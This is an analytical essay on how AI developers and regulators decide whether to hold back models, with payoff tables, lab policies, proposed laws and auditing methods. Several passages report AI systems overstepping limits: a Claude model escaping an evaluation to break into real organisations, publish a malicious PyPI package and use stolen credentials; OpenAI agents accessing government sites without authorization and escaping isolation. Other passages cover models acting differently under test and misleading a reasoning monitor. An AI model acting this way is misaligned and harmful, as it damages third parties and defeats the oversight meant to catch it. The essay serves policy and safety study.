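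The new approach is closer to expected-value reasoning. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undiscovered severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behavior. Such phrases are hard to compare with a threshold because one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 5%, and those figures lead to different decisions in the release table.

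Anthropic may also count only the risk that its models add to what other companies' models would cause anyway. If this marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report.

Marginal analysis can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model, and that two such releases do no more damage than one. If the developer's model is dangerous, choosing limited over full release then avoids an expected loss of 94 units instead of 940. The highest chance of danger at which the developer would release in full rises from 3.1% to about 24%, the same as for a company that bears only a tenth of the losses. If every developer reasons this way, each may conclude that its own release adds little harm because a rival will probably release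 anyway, and so they all release dangerous models.

Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and it has not yet matched them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against developers whose safety is uncertain. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so.

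A highly capable model here is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

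If the threshold is met, Anthropic would have to pause only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company has largely given up "hard commitments and barriers to releasing models" in favor of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The objection is fair, because a company under commercial pressure now decides whether the benefits are large enough. But the old promise required safeguards that Anthropic thought it might be unable to build, so it might have had to break or rewrite the promise when it mattered most.

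### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches "high" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. At the "critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework defines a disaster by its size and then requires the company to guard against it. OpenAI can relax the requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

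The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A group of senior staff must approve the safety case before a general release. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level so that it has time to prepare. As in OpenAI's framework, the acceptable probability of harm is a matter of judgment.

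The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rule on when to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define in advance what makes each systemic risk acceptable, usually as risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. They may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they find all the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

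Signatories must also add a safety margin to allow for errors in their tests and safeguards. This is a simple form of robust optimization. If a developer estimates a 2% chance of danger and doubles it as a margin, the resulting 4% is above the 3.1% threshold in the release table, and the developer limits the release. But the code leaves the criteria and the size of the margin largely to the companies, so two signatories could follow it and still make different decisions about similar models.

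### Amodei's proposed law

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation for companies at or near the frontier of AI. It would require risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Governments could block a release, or training and use inside a company, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Governments would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would also block models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

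These powers depend on a judgment about risk, while Amodei's speed limit is a fixed delay. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from designing their successors in a loop that people no longer understand. An agency could later make the wait much longer, which would bring it closer to the adaptive speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory.

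A fixed wait requires no estimate of danger, but a regulator still needs some reason to choose 60 days over 14 or 600. Suppose holding a model in the release table for 90 days loses the usual 10 units, and the loss grows in proportion to time. As before, a 90-day hold then needs a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 1000 to break even. A 14-day hold loses only about 1.6 units and needs a 0.16% chance, but it leaves much less time to discover anything. The loss from Amodei's wait should be smaller than these figures imply, because a company could still sell the model while it waited.

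Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment. Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh's list of the company's measures clarifies its six-week delay. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Separately, it paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

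Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, in which case six such waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei rejects a longer general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

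### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants more delay than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates of how much time each of his measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
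|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The group estimates that the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

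*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests four measures the United States could adopt. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies might have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The government could replace this with quotas, such as at least 70% of computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable.

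Another option is to make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. This is at least three times as long as Amodei's wait. The delay would slow progress and postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

Lifland and colleagues consider a maximum level of risk the ideal measure, if a government could carry it out well. For example, a company would have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

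A company that stayed just below a limit of 1% a month would create a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. If three companies did so independently, the combined yearly risk would be about 30%. In Jones's model, a planner at today's consumption would accept a risk of 1% a month only if AI made the economy grow by more than about 72% a year.

Lifland and colleagues call assessments of this kind subjective, which makes the limit vulnerable to a hostile or incompetent government. Lifland's later article favors caps on the computing power used for AI research and argues that regulators should not yet base pacing on safety cases. The group cares about the probability of catastrophe but for now prefers to regulate quantities auditors can measure.

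The deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore require an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. They also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal.

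### Sacks and the case for liability

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes Axios reporting. The concern is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks described fears about AI as "becoming a panic" and said developers should be responsible for safety. Some people who want regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but should not leave Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

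Any system of approvals and licensed testers risks regulatory capture, because large companies can afford the paperwork and get to know the officials. This is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the companies with the newest models, including Anthropic.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to be careful, and no official has to estimate the danger in advance. For harms such as deleted files or a small data breach, liability could bring a company's reasoning close to the expected-value rule for society as a whole.

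Liability works less well when the damage exceeds the company's assets, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Suppose the developer in the release table owns assets worth 100 units. If its model is dangerous, a full release costs it 100, however much harm it does to others, while a limited release costs it 60. The limited release saves the company only 40 units, so it would release the model in full at any chance of danger up to 43%. A company that could pay for all the damage would do so only up to 3.1%.

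Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, although he considers Anthropic's approach to safety inadequate.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used that level. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. It therefore strengthened security against theft of the model and used classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. In 2026, Anthropic described decisions of this kind as "a precautionary approach" and said it had been able to put the safeguards in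 place at reasonable cost.

This restricted how people could use the model rather than pausing its release. It corresponds to limited release in the release table, but the real safeguards probably gave up less than the table's 30% of the benefits, because most customers never ask about weapons. Suppose they gave up only 5 units, making the payoff 95 if the model is safe and still −60 if it is dangerous. Expected-value reasoning then favors the safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.5%, instead of 3.1%, and favors holding the model only above 68%. Minimax regret also favors releasing with safeguards. Under maximin, Anthropic would still have held the model.

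Anthropic used a form of worst-case reasoning when it treated the model as dangerous because it could not show otherwise. It then applied the safeguards its policy specified for a dangerous model and considered the remaining risk acceptable, rather than choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss.

Anthropic could make this choice because it had already built the ASL-3 safeguards. It had published plans for them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. Without them, it could only have released the model with weaker protection or held it back. In the release table, a developer with only those two options releases the model in full whenever the chance of danger is below 10%, even though a safer plan would be better for most of that range.

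### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Alyssa Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company would not release the model, and Zeff reports that it would work on the safety of future models instead. OpenAI therefore seems to have abandoned this version rather than postponed it.

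Jain said OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorized behavior. That sounds like weighing benefits against harms, while a "bar" sounds like a fixed minimum. Jain also told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas of safety, which suggests a third standard, that a new model should not be less trustworthy than the one it replaces. None of these statements includes an estimate of the probability or size of the harm. Neither dishonesty nor acting without permission is among the three areas of severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so the company was apparently willing to stop a release for problems outside its written thresholds.

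OpenAI expected its next models to be both safer and more capable, so holding back the current model was a better option than the hold in the original release table. Suppose a safe successor arrives after one delay and brings the usual 100 units. Holding is then worth 90 units whether or not the current model is dangerous. Holding has the highest worst-case payoff and the smallest maximum regret, and it also has the highest expected value when the chance of danger exceeds 0.9%.

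Here is what each rule requires with these adjusted payoffs:

| Rule | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release with safeguards if the chance of danger is 0.5% to 68% | Hold if the chance of danger is above 0.9% |
| Maximin | Hold | Hold |
| Minimax regret | Release with safeguards | Hold |
| Developer's decision | Release with safeguards | Hold |

OpenAI's decision was therefore easier to justify than a permanent hold, and it did not require an extreme fear of disaster. The calculation assumes that the successor will be safe, but GPT-6.1 Astra was itself a successor and was less honest than the model before it.

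OpenAI had taken a broader step the week before by pausing the training of its most advanced models. It did so after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set no fixed length and stated no probability, so the pause's duration depends on how much confidence the company's leaders require.

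## When the bound or the estimate is wrong

The case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra depended on the assumption that its successor would be safe. The choices in the release table depend on similar guesses, and one wrong number can change the choice under each rule.

### One wrong entry

If fully releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the break-even chance of danger drops from 3.1% to 0.3%. A developer who puts the chance at 1% and maximizes expected value therefore switches to limited release. The developer would make the same switch for any loss above 3,030 units, about three times the original figure.

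Minimax regret is more sensitive to the loss from a limited release. Suppose the limits fail, perhaps because a vetted customer resells access, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 500 instead of 60. The largest regret of limited release rises from 50 to 490, while that of holding stays at 110, so the developer now holds. Any loss above 120 would have the same effect.

A developer who follows maximin holds the model because the worst payoff from holding seems to be −10. But a less careful developer may use the delay to release a similar model first, causing a loss of 1,200 if such models are dangerous. The worst payoff from holding is then −1,200, compared with −60 for limited release, so maximin selects limited release.

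| Corrected entry (dangerous model) | Expected value at 1% danger | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release now | Hold | Limited release |
| Full release loses 10,000 | **Limited release** | Hold | Limited release |
| Limited release loses 500 | Release now | Hold | **Hold** |
| Holding loses 1,200 | Release now | **Limited release** | Limited release |

Each correction changes the choice under only one rule, because the rules depend on different entries. A developer who uses maximin can misjudge the catastrophic loss by a factor of ten and still make the same choice. But if they are wrong about the safety of holding, the actual loss may be 120 times the supposed maximum.

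### Dangers outside the set, and sets that are too wide

Bound misspecification is an error in the assumed worst case or uncertainty set, such as omitting a real danger. A robust rule guarantees a minimum payoff only if the truth lies inside the set. Greater caution about the listed dangers does not help with an unlisted one. For example, a developer who raises the chance of danger in the release table to 100% still hasn't considered the careless rival.

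The Bayesian guardrail has the same weakness, because its bounds require some prior weight on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that if that theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight settles on the available theories closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the guardrail for the folder considers only two theories, which put the chance of harm from a deletion at 0.1% and 2%, and the true chance is 60%. As records of similar deletions accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to the 2% theory. The cautious estimate can never exceed 2%, however low α is. Comparing predicted and actual harm would soon expose such a large error, but only after the agent had deleted files that people needed.

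Including every conceivable danger creates the opposite problem. In an example from *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a regulator using maximin would have to reject a life-saving heart drug because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious danger.

In the release table, someone who wants the model held could add a third state in which the limits leak and a limited release loses 500. Holding the model then becomes the minimax-regret choice, whether the chance of a leak is one in three or one in a billion. Neither maximin nor minimax regret determines which dangers are serious enough to list, so someone has to decide that separately.

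### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Under expected-value reasoning, an unlikely danger normally counts for little because the decision maker multiplies it by a small probability. This fails if the possible losses grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose that a dangerous model, fully released, causes a loss of 1000 with probability 1/2, 2000 with probability 1/4, 4000 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. The expected loss is

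1/2 × 1000 + 1/4 × 2000 + 1/8 × 4000 + … = 500 + 500 + 500 + …,

which is infinite. A developer who maximizes expected value would then reject full release at any chance of danger above zero.

In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are much more common than in a normal distribution (the bell curve). Phillips-Robins gives the example of American stock prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails.

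The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates imply a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 5°C. If the distribution is normal, there is little chance of warming above about 6°C. If it is fat-tailed, the chance of warming above 10°C is more than 1%. Nobody knows which distribution is correct.

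Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that such a tail can make the expected loss infinite even though people cannot lose more than everything they consume. The theorem assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Jones's notation, with a curvature γ of 2, utility is −1/c, so each halving of consumption roughly doubles the utility loss. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, the expected loss is the endless sum above. The probabilities in Weitzman's theorem shrink even more slowly, so the expected loss is infinite for any γ above 1. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk.

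Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, objected to the assumption that losses of utility can be unlimited. Phillips-Robins points out that extinction limits how much utility can be lost, and that people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept some risk of dying in exchange for other things. A limit makes the expected loss finite, but the decision may then depend on where the analyst sets the limit.

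If the doubling losses in the release table stop at 16,000, with the remaining probability assigned to that figure, the expected loss from a dangerous model is 3,000. At a 1% chance of danger, full release is then worth 69, just ahead of limited release at 68.7. If the losses stop at 32,000, the expected loss is 3,500 and full release is worth 64. The choice therefore depends on how large the loss is in about 3% of the cases where the model is dangerous.

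Without a limit on losses, the problem affects the cautious options too. If a dangerous model has even a one-in-a-million chance of escaping from a limited release and causing the same series of losses, the expected loss from limited release is also infinite. The same applies to holding if someone might steal the model. Expected value then cannot rank the options, just as maximin could not when every option might end in catastrophe.

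### Tiny probabilities in government analysis

A finite but enormous loss can still dominate an expected-value calculation. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of at least $600 million. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could destroy the Earth. If the mere suggestion of extinction were enough to justify a ban, a regulator would have had to ban accelerators.

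Ignoring all tiny probabilities is also unsatisfactory. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success to save many times more lives. If they keep accepting such trades, they eventually prefer a tiny chance of saving an immense number of people to a near-certainty of saving a million. To avoid this, they have to refuse one of the trades, even though each one looks like an improvement.

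Phillips-Robins thinks a Bayesian can avoid most of the trouble in practice. An extravagant claim usually relies on an unreliable estimate, so the analyst should give it little weight compared with what is generally known about similar policies. In some models, the expected value even falls as the claimed payoff rises. This argument works well for the strangelet case but is less useful for AI, because many people who worry about an AI catastrophe put its probability at several percent or more.

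These questions matter to American agencies because they must analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations under White House guidance known as Circular A-4. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that no public federal analysis had tried to value the regulation of misaligned or hostile AI. The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies to leave some small and uncertain risks of disaster out of their analyses by rounding them down to zero.

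The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that when probability estimates have no credible basis, maximin and maximax are "equally rational". Phillips-Robins replies that officials have to choose anyway, and that they should respond to poor estimates by improving them. Agencies should therefore start with a cost-benefit analysis that allows for fat tails. If the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they should also explain in words why the policy makes sense.

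Such an explanation would give the public and Congress something to examine. But the proposal does not specify what an agency should do when the calculation favors a restriction and the verbal case for it is weak. This is likely to be the difficult situation with a new AI system.

### When a sealed test was not sealed

The release table assigns holding a loss of 10 units even when the developer uses the delay to test the model. This assumes a model cannot hurt anyone while its developer tests it. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that this assumption had been false for some of its tests.

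Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The models broke into the systems of three real organizations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

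In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic runs such tests without its usual safeguards to measure what a model can do, and acknowledges that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The assumption that the test was isolated therefore justified removing the other protections. When that assumption proved false, little else kept the model from reaching the internet.

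In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents involved the same testing partner and an open internet connection that nobody had noticed, so the chance of a break-in was much higher in some runs than in others. The overall rate is therefore less reassuring than it would be if each run had a small, independent chance of going wrong.

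Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misbehavior this serious. According to its later assessment, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In a replica Anthropic built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse elsewhere, which weakens any bound based on tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of such awareness or because of better training.

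Checking the network connections beforehand could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have prevented the one that prompted Anthropic's review, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A developer can verify that a test environment is isolated as designed and still be wrong about whether a capable model can get out.

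### Laws that count training operations

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers, and training compute is a convenient measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

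In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so it is comparable with the legal threshold.

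Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, but not when it releases a model below the threshold. The company may still be covered, because training one larger model makes it a frontier developer. The threshold is a better test of which companies to regulate than of which models are dangerous.

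When the law was new, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of a different error, "scope creep", in which cheaper computing and growing investment would bring more developers over the threshold. But training methods also became more efficient, so developers could build very capable models without crossing it.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, along with some that pose little danger. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic used the same figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks's objection that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

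A lower threshold also goes out of date. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction works for only about 15 months before equally capable models fall below the threshold again.

The same trend affects international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. LessWrong user backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous, since Anthropic said "most" of its models and the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

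Even a well-placed threshold covers only the events that lawmakers thought to include. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

### Comparing the remedies

A safety margin protects against errors in the size of a known loss. Widening the set of possibilities can also cover dangers that were left out, but only if somebody thinks of them. The next table applies both methods to the release table. The margins multiply every loss from a dangerous model by the same factor, and the last row uses all three corrected entries at once.

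| Remedy | Expected value at 1% danger | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the losses | Release now | Hold | Limited release |
| Multiply the losses by 10 | Limited release | Hold | Hold |
| Include all three errors | Limited release | Limited release | Limited release |

Doubling the losses changes none of the choices. Multiplying them by ten corrects the expected-value choice, and also the minimax regret choice if the limits leak. It does not correct the maximin choice, because it raises the loss from holding to only 100 units, far below the 1,200 that a careless rival could cause. If the limits do not leak, the larger margin leads a developer who uses minimax regret to hold a model that could have had a limited release.

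Including all three errors makes the rules agree, because holding is no longer safe and limited release is now better in both states. This agreement depends on the numbers, and wider sets will often make a regulator more restrictive. But the example shows why a developer should look for dangers in every option, including the one that seems safe.

Another remedy is to use several triggers, so a model that gets past one may still set off another. Suppose each of three triggers misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly restrains 5% of safe ones. If the errors are independent and any one trigger is enough to restrain a model, only 0.8% of dangerous models escape all three, but about 14% of safe models are wrongly restrained. If all three triggers rely on the same false assumption, they may still miss close to 20% of dangerous models.

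Anthropic's incidents show how protections can depend on the same assumption. When the company checked afterward which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins, its live blocking monitors reliably detected such behavior. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor adds little protection if the argument the model used to justify its actions can also mislead the monitor.

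For laws, the additional triggers could be spending or measured capabilities. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easy to audit, but it falls as training becomes more efficient, so a spending trigger may fail at the same time as a limit on operations.

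OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might create new safety problems.

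Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development that AI carries out. These are closer to the dangers regulators care about. But the first two still depend on tests, so a model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested could distort both.

Scheduled revision is best suited to errors that grow over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter, whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with the annual recommendations, according to a California Assembly analysis. A threshold that misses new models will therefore stay in force until the legislature changes it.

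If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that is right on the day of an annual review will be six times too high by the next one. The regulator could set the threshold at a sixth of the current figure, accepting that it will cover some less capable models at first, or review it more often. With a review every three months, dividing the current figure by about 1.6 would be enough. Revising the threshold cannot undo harm from a model released between reviews, so it works best alongside a trigger that does not depend on computing power.

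## How a restraint rule can be audited

An outside auditor can catch some of these errors by examining how the developer reached its decision. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its rule, whether its inputs were reasonable at the time, and whether the results were good. A decision can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose the developer in the release table estimates a 1% chance of danger, maximizes expected value and releases the model in full. If the model proves dangerous, the result is terrible, but the developer followed its rule, and its inputs were reasonable if 1% was a fair reading of the evidence. Another developer might ignore a sound estimate of 20% and release anyway. An auditor who looked only at results would approve that release four times in five, because nothing bad would have happened.

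An auditor can check whether the developer followed its rule just by repeating the calculation, which makes this the easiest thing to check. But the developer must have named the rule in advance. Each option in the release table is the best choice under one of the rules, so a developer that picks its rule afterward can defend any option.

### Records to make before the decision

Each kind of rule needs its own record. A developer can leave a dated copy with the auditor so nobody can edit it after the outcome is known.

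| Rule | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The probability of each state, the payoffs, the source of each number, and whose losses count |
| Maximin or minimax regret | The options, states and payoffs, and the reason for excluding any danger that someone raised |
| Robust rule | The uncertainty set, its size, and the reason for that size |
| Guardrail | The thresholds, the calibration data, and a log of every proposed action and what the guardrail did |

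Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for guardrails. Developers would state which policy the guardrail enforces, its target rates of misses and false blocks, which population the calibration examples came from, and whether the agent can see that the guardrail has blocked it.

An auditor who reviews blocked actions needs a log that records where each instruction came from as well as the action itself. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with identical text. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other, it came from untrusted material that a tool had returned. A judge model given only the action can do no better than chance at telling which call is unauthorized. When judges were also given the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56%.

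### Gaming the inputs

A developer can follow its rule exactly and still get the answer it wants by changing the inputs to the calculation. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy".

Suppose the developer believes the chance of danger is 4%. Under the expected-value rule it should choose limited release, but it can justify full release by writing down 3% instead. It can get the same result by keeping the 4% and writing down 750 units instead of 1000 as the loss from a dangerous full release.

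Small changes like these do not affect the choice under maximin. To justify full release, the developer has to declare the dangerous state not credible and remove it from the list. Full release then dominates the other two options. Dominitz and Manski describe the general error of listing too few states, which makes some options look dominated when they are not. They also describe the opposite error, which they call nihilism, of listing so many states that the decision maker disregards credible information. A regulator who wants to hold back a model can justify doing so by listing too many states.

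Under maxmin expected utility, the developer can lower the top of its range from 4% to 3%. With a guardrail, it can calibrate on easily recognized harmful examples to make the miss rate look low.

A missing scenario is probably the easiest of these to detect if the auditor has compiled a separate list of dangers from incident reports and outside testers. The auditor can then compare that list with the developer's, but may still be unable to prove that the developer left a danger out in bad faith. A smaller uncertainty set is also fairly easy to notice if the auditor has records of earlier decisions. The set's size mostly reflects how cautious the developer wants to be, and there is seldom a good reason for that to change from one model to the next.

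A slightly lowered probability is the hardest to detect, because both 3% and 4% may be defensible. The auditor can calculate how much each input would have to change to alter the decision. An estimate of 3% deserves close attention when the threshold is 3.1%, and a series of estimates just below the threshold deserves even more. It is better to get the probability from people who do not know the payoffs and so cannot work out the threshold.

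### The outcomes that restraint hides

Judging the results is difficult for another reason. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm.

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 actions and blocks 40 of them, and 2 of the 960 it allows prove harmful. If none of the blocked actions would have caused harm, the harm rate without the guardrail would be 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. If all of them would have, the rate would be 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%, and an auditor cannot narrow this range from the guardrail's log alone.

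Dominitz and Manski give the general formula for missing outcomes. Let γ be the unknown share of blocked actions that would have been harmful. Then

harm rate = 0.96 × (2/960) + 0.04 × γ = 0.002 + 0.04γ.

Since γ can be anything from 0 to 1, the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 4%. Collecting more data with the same blocking rate would not narrow the range, even after a million actions.

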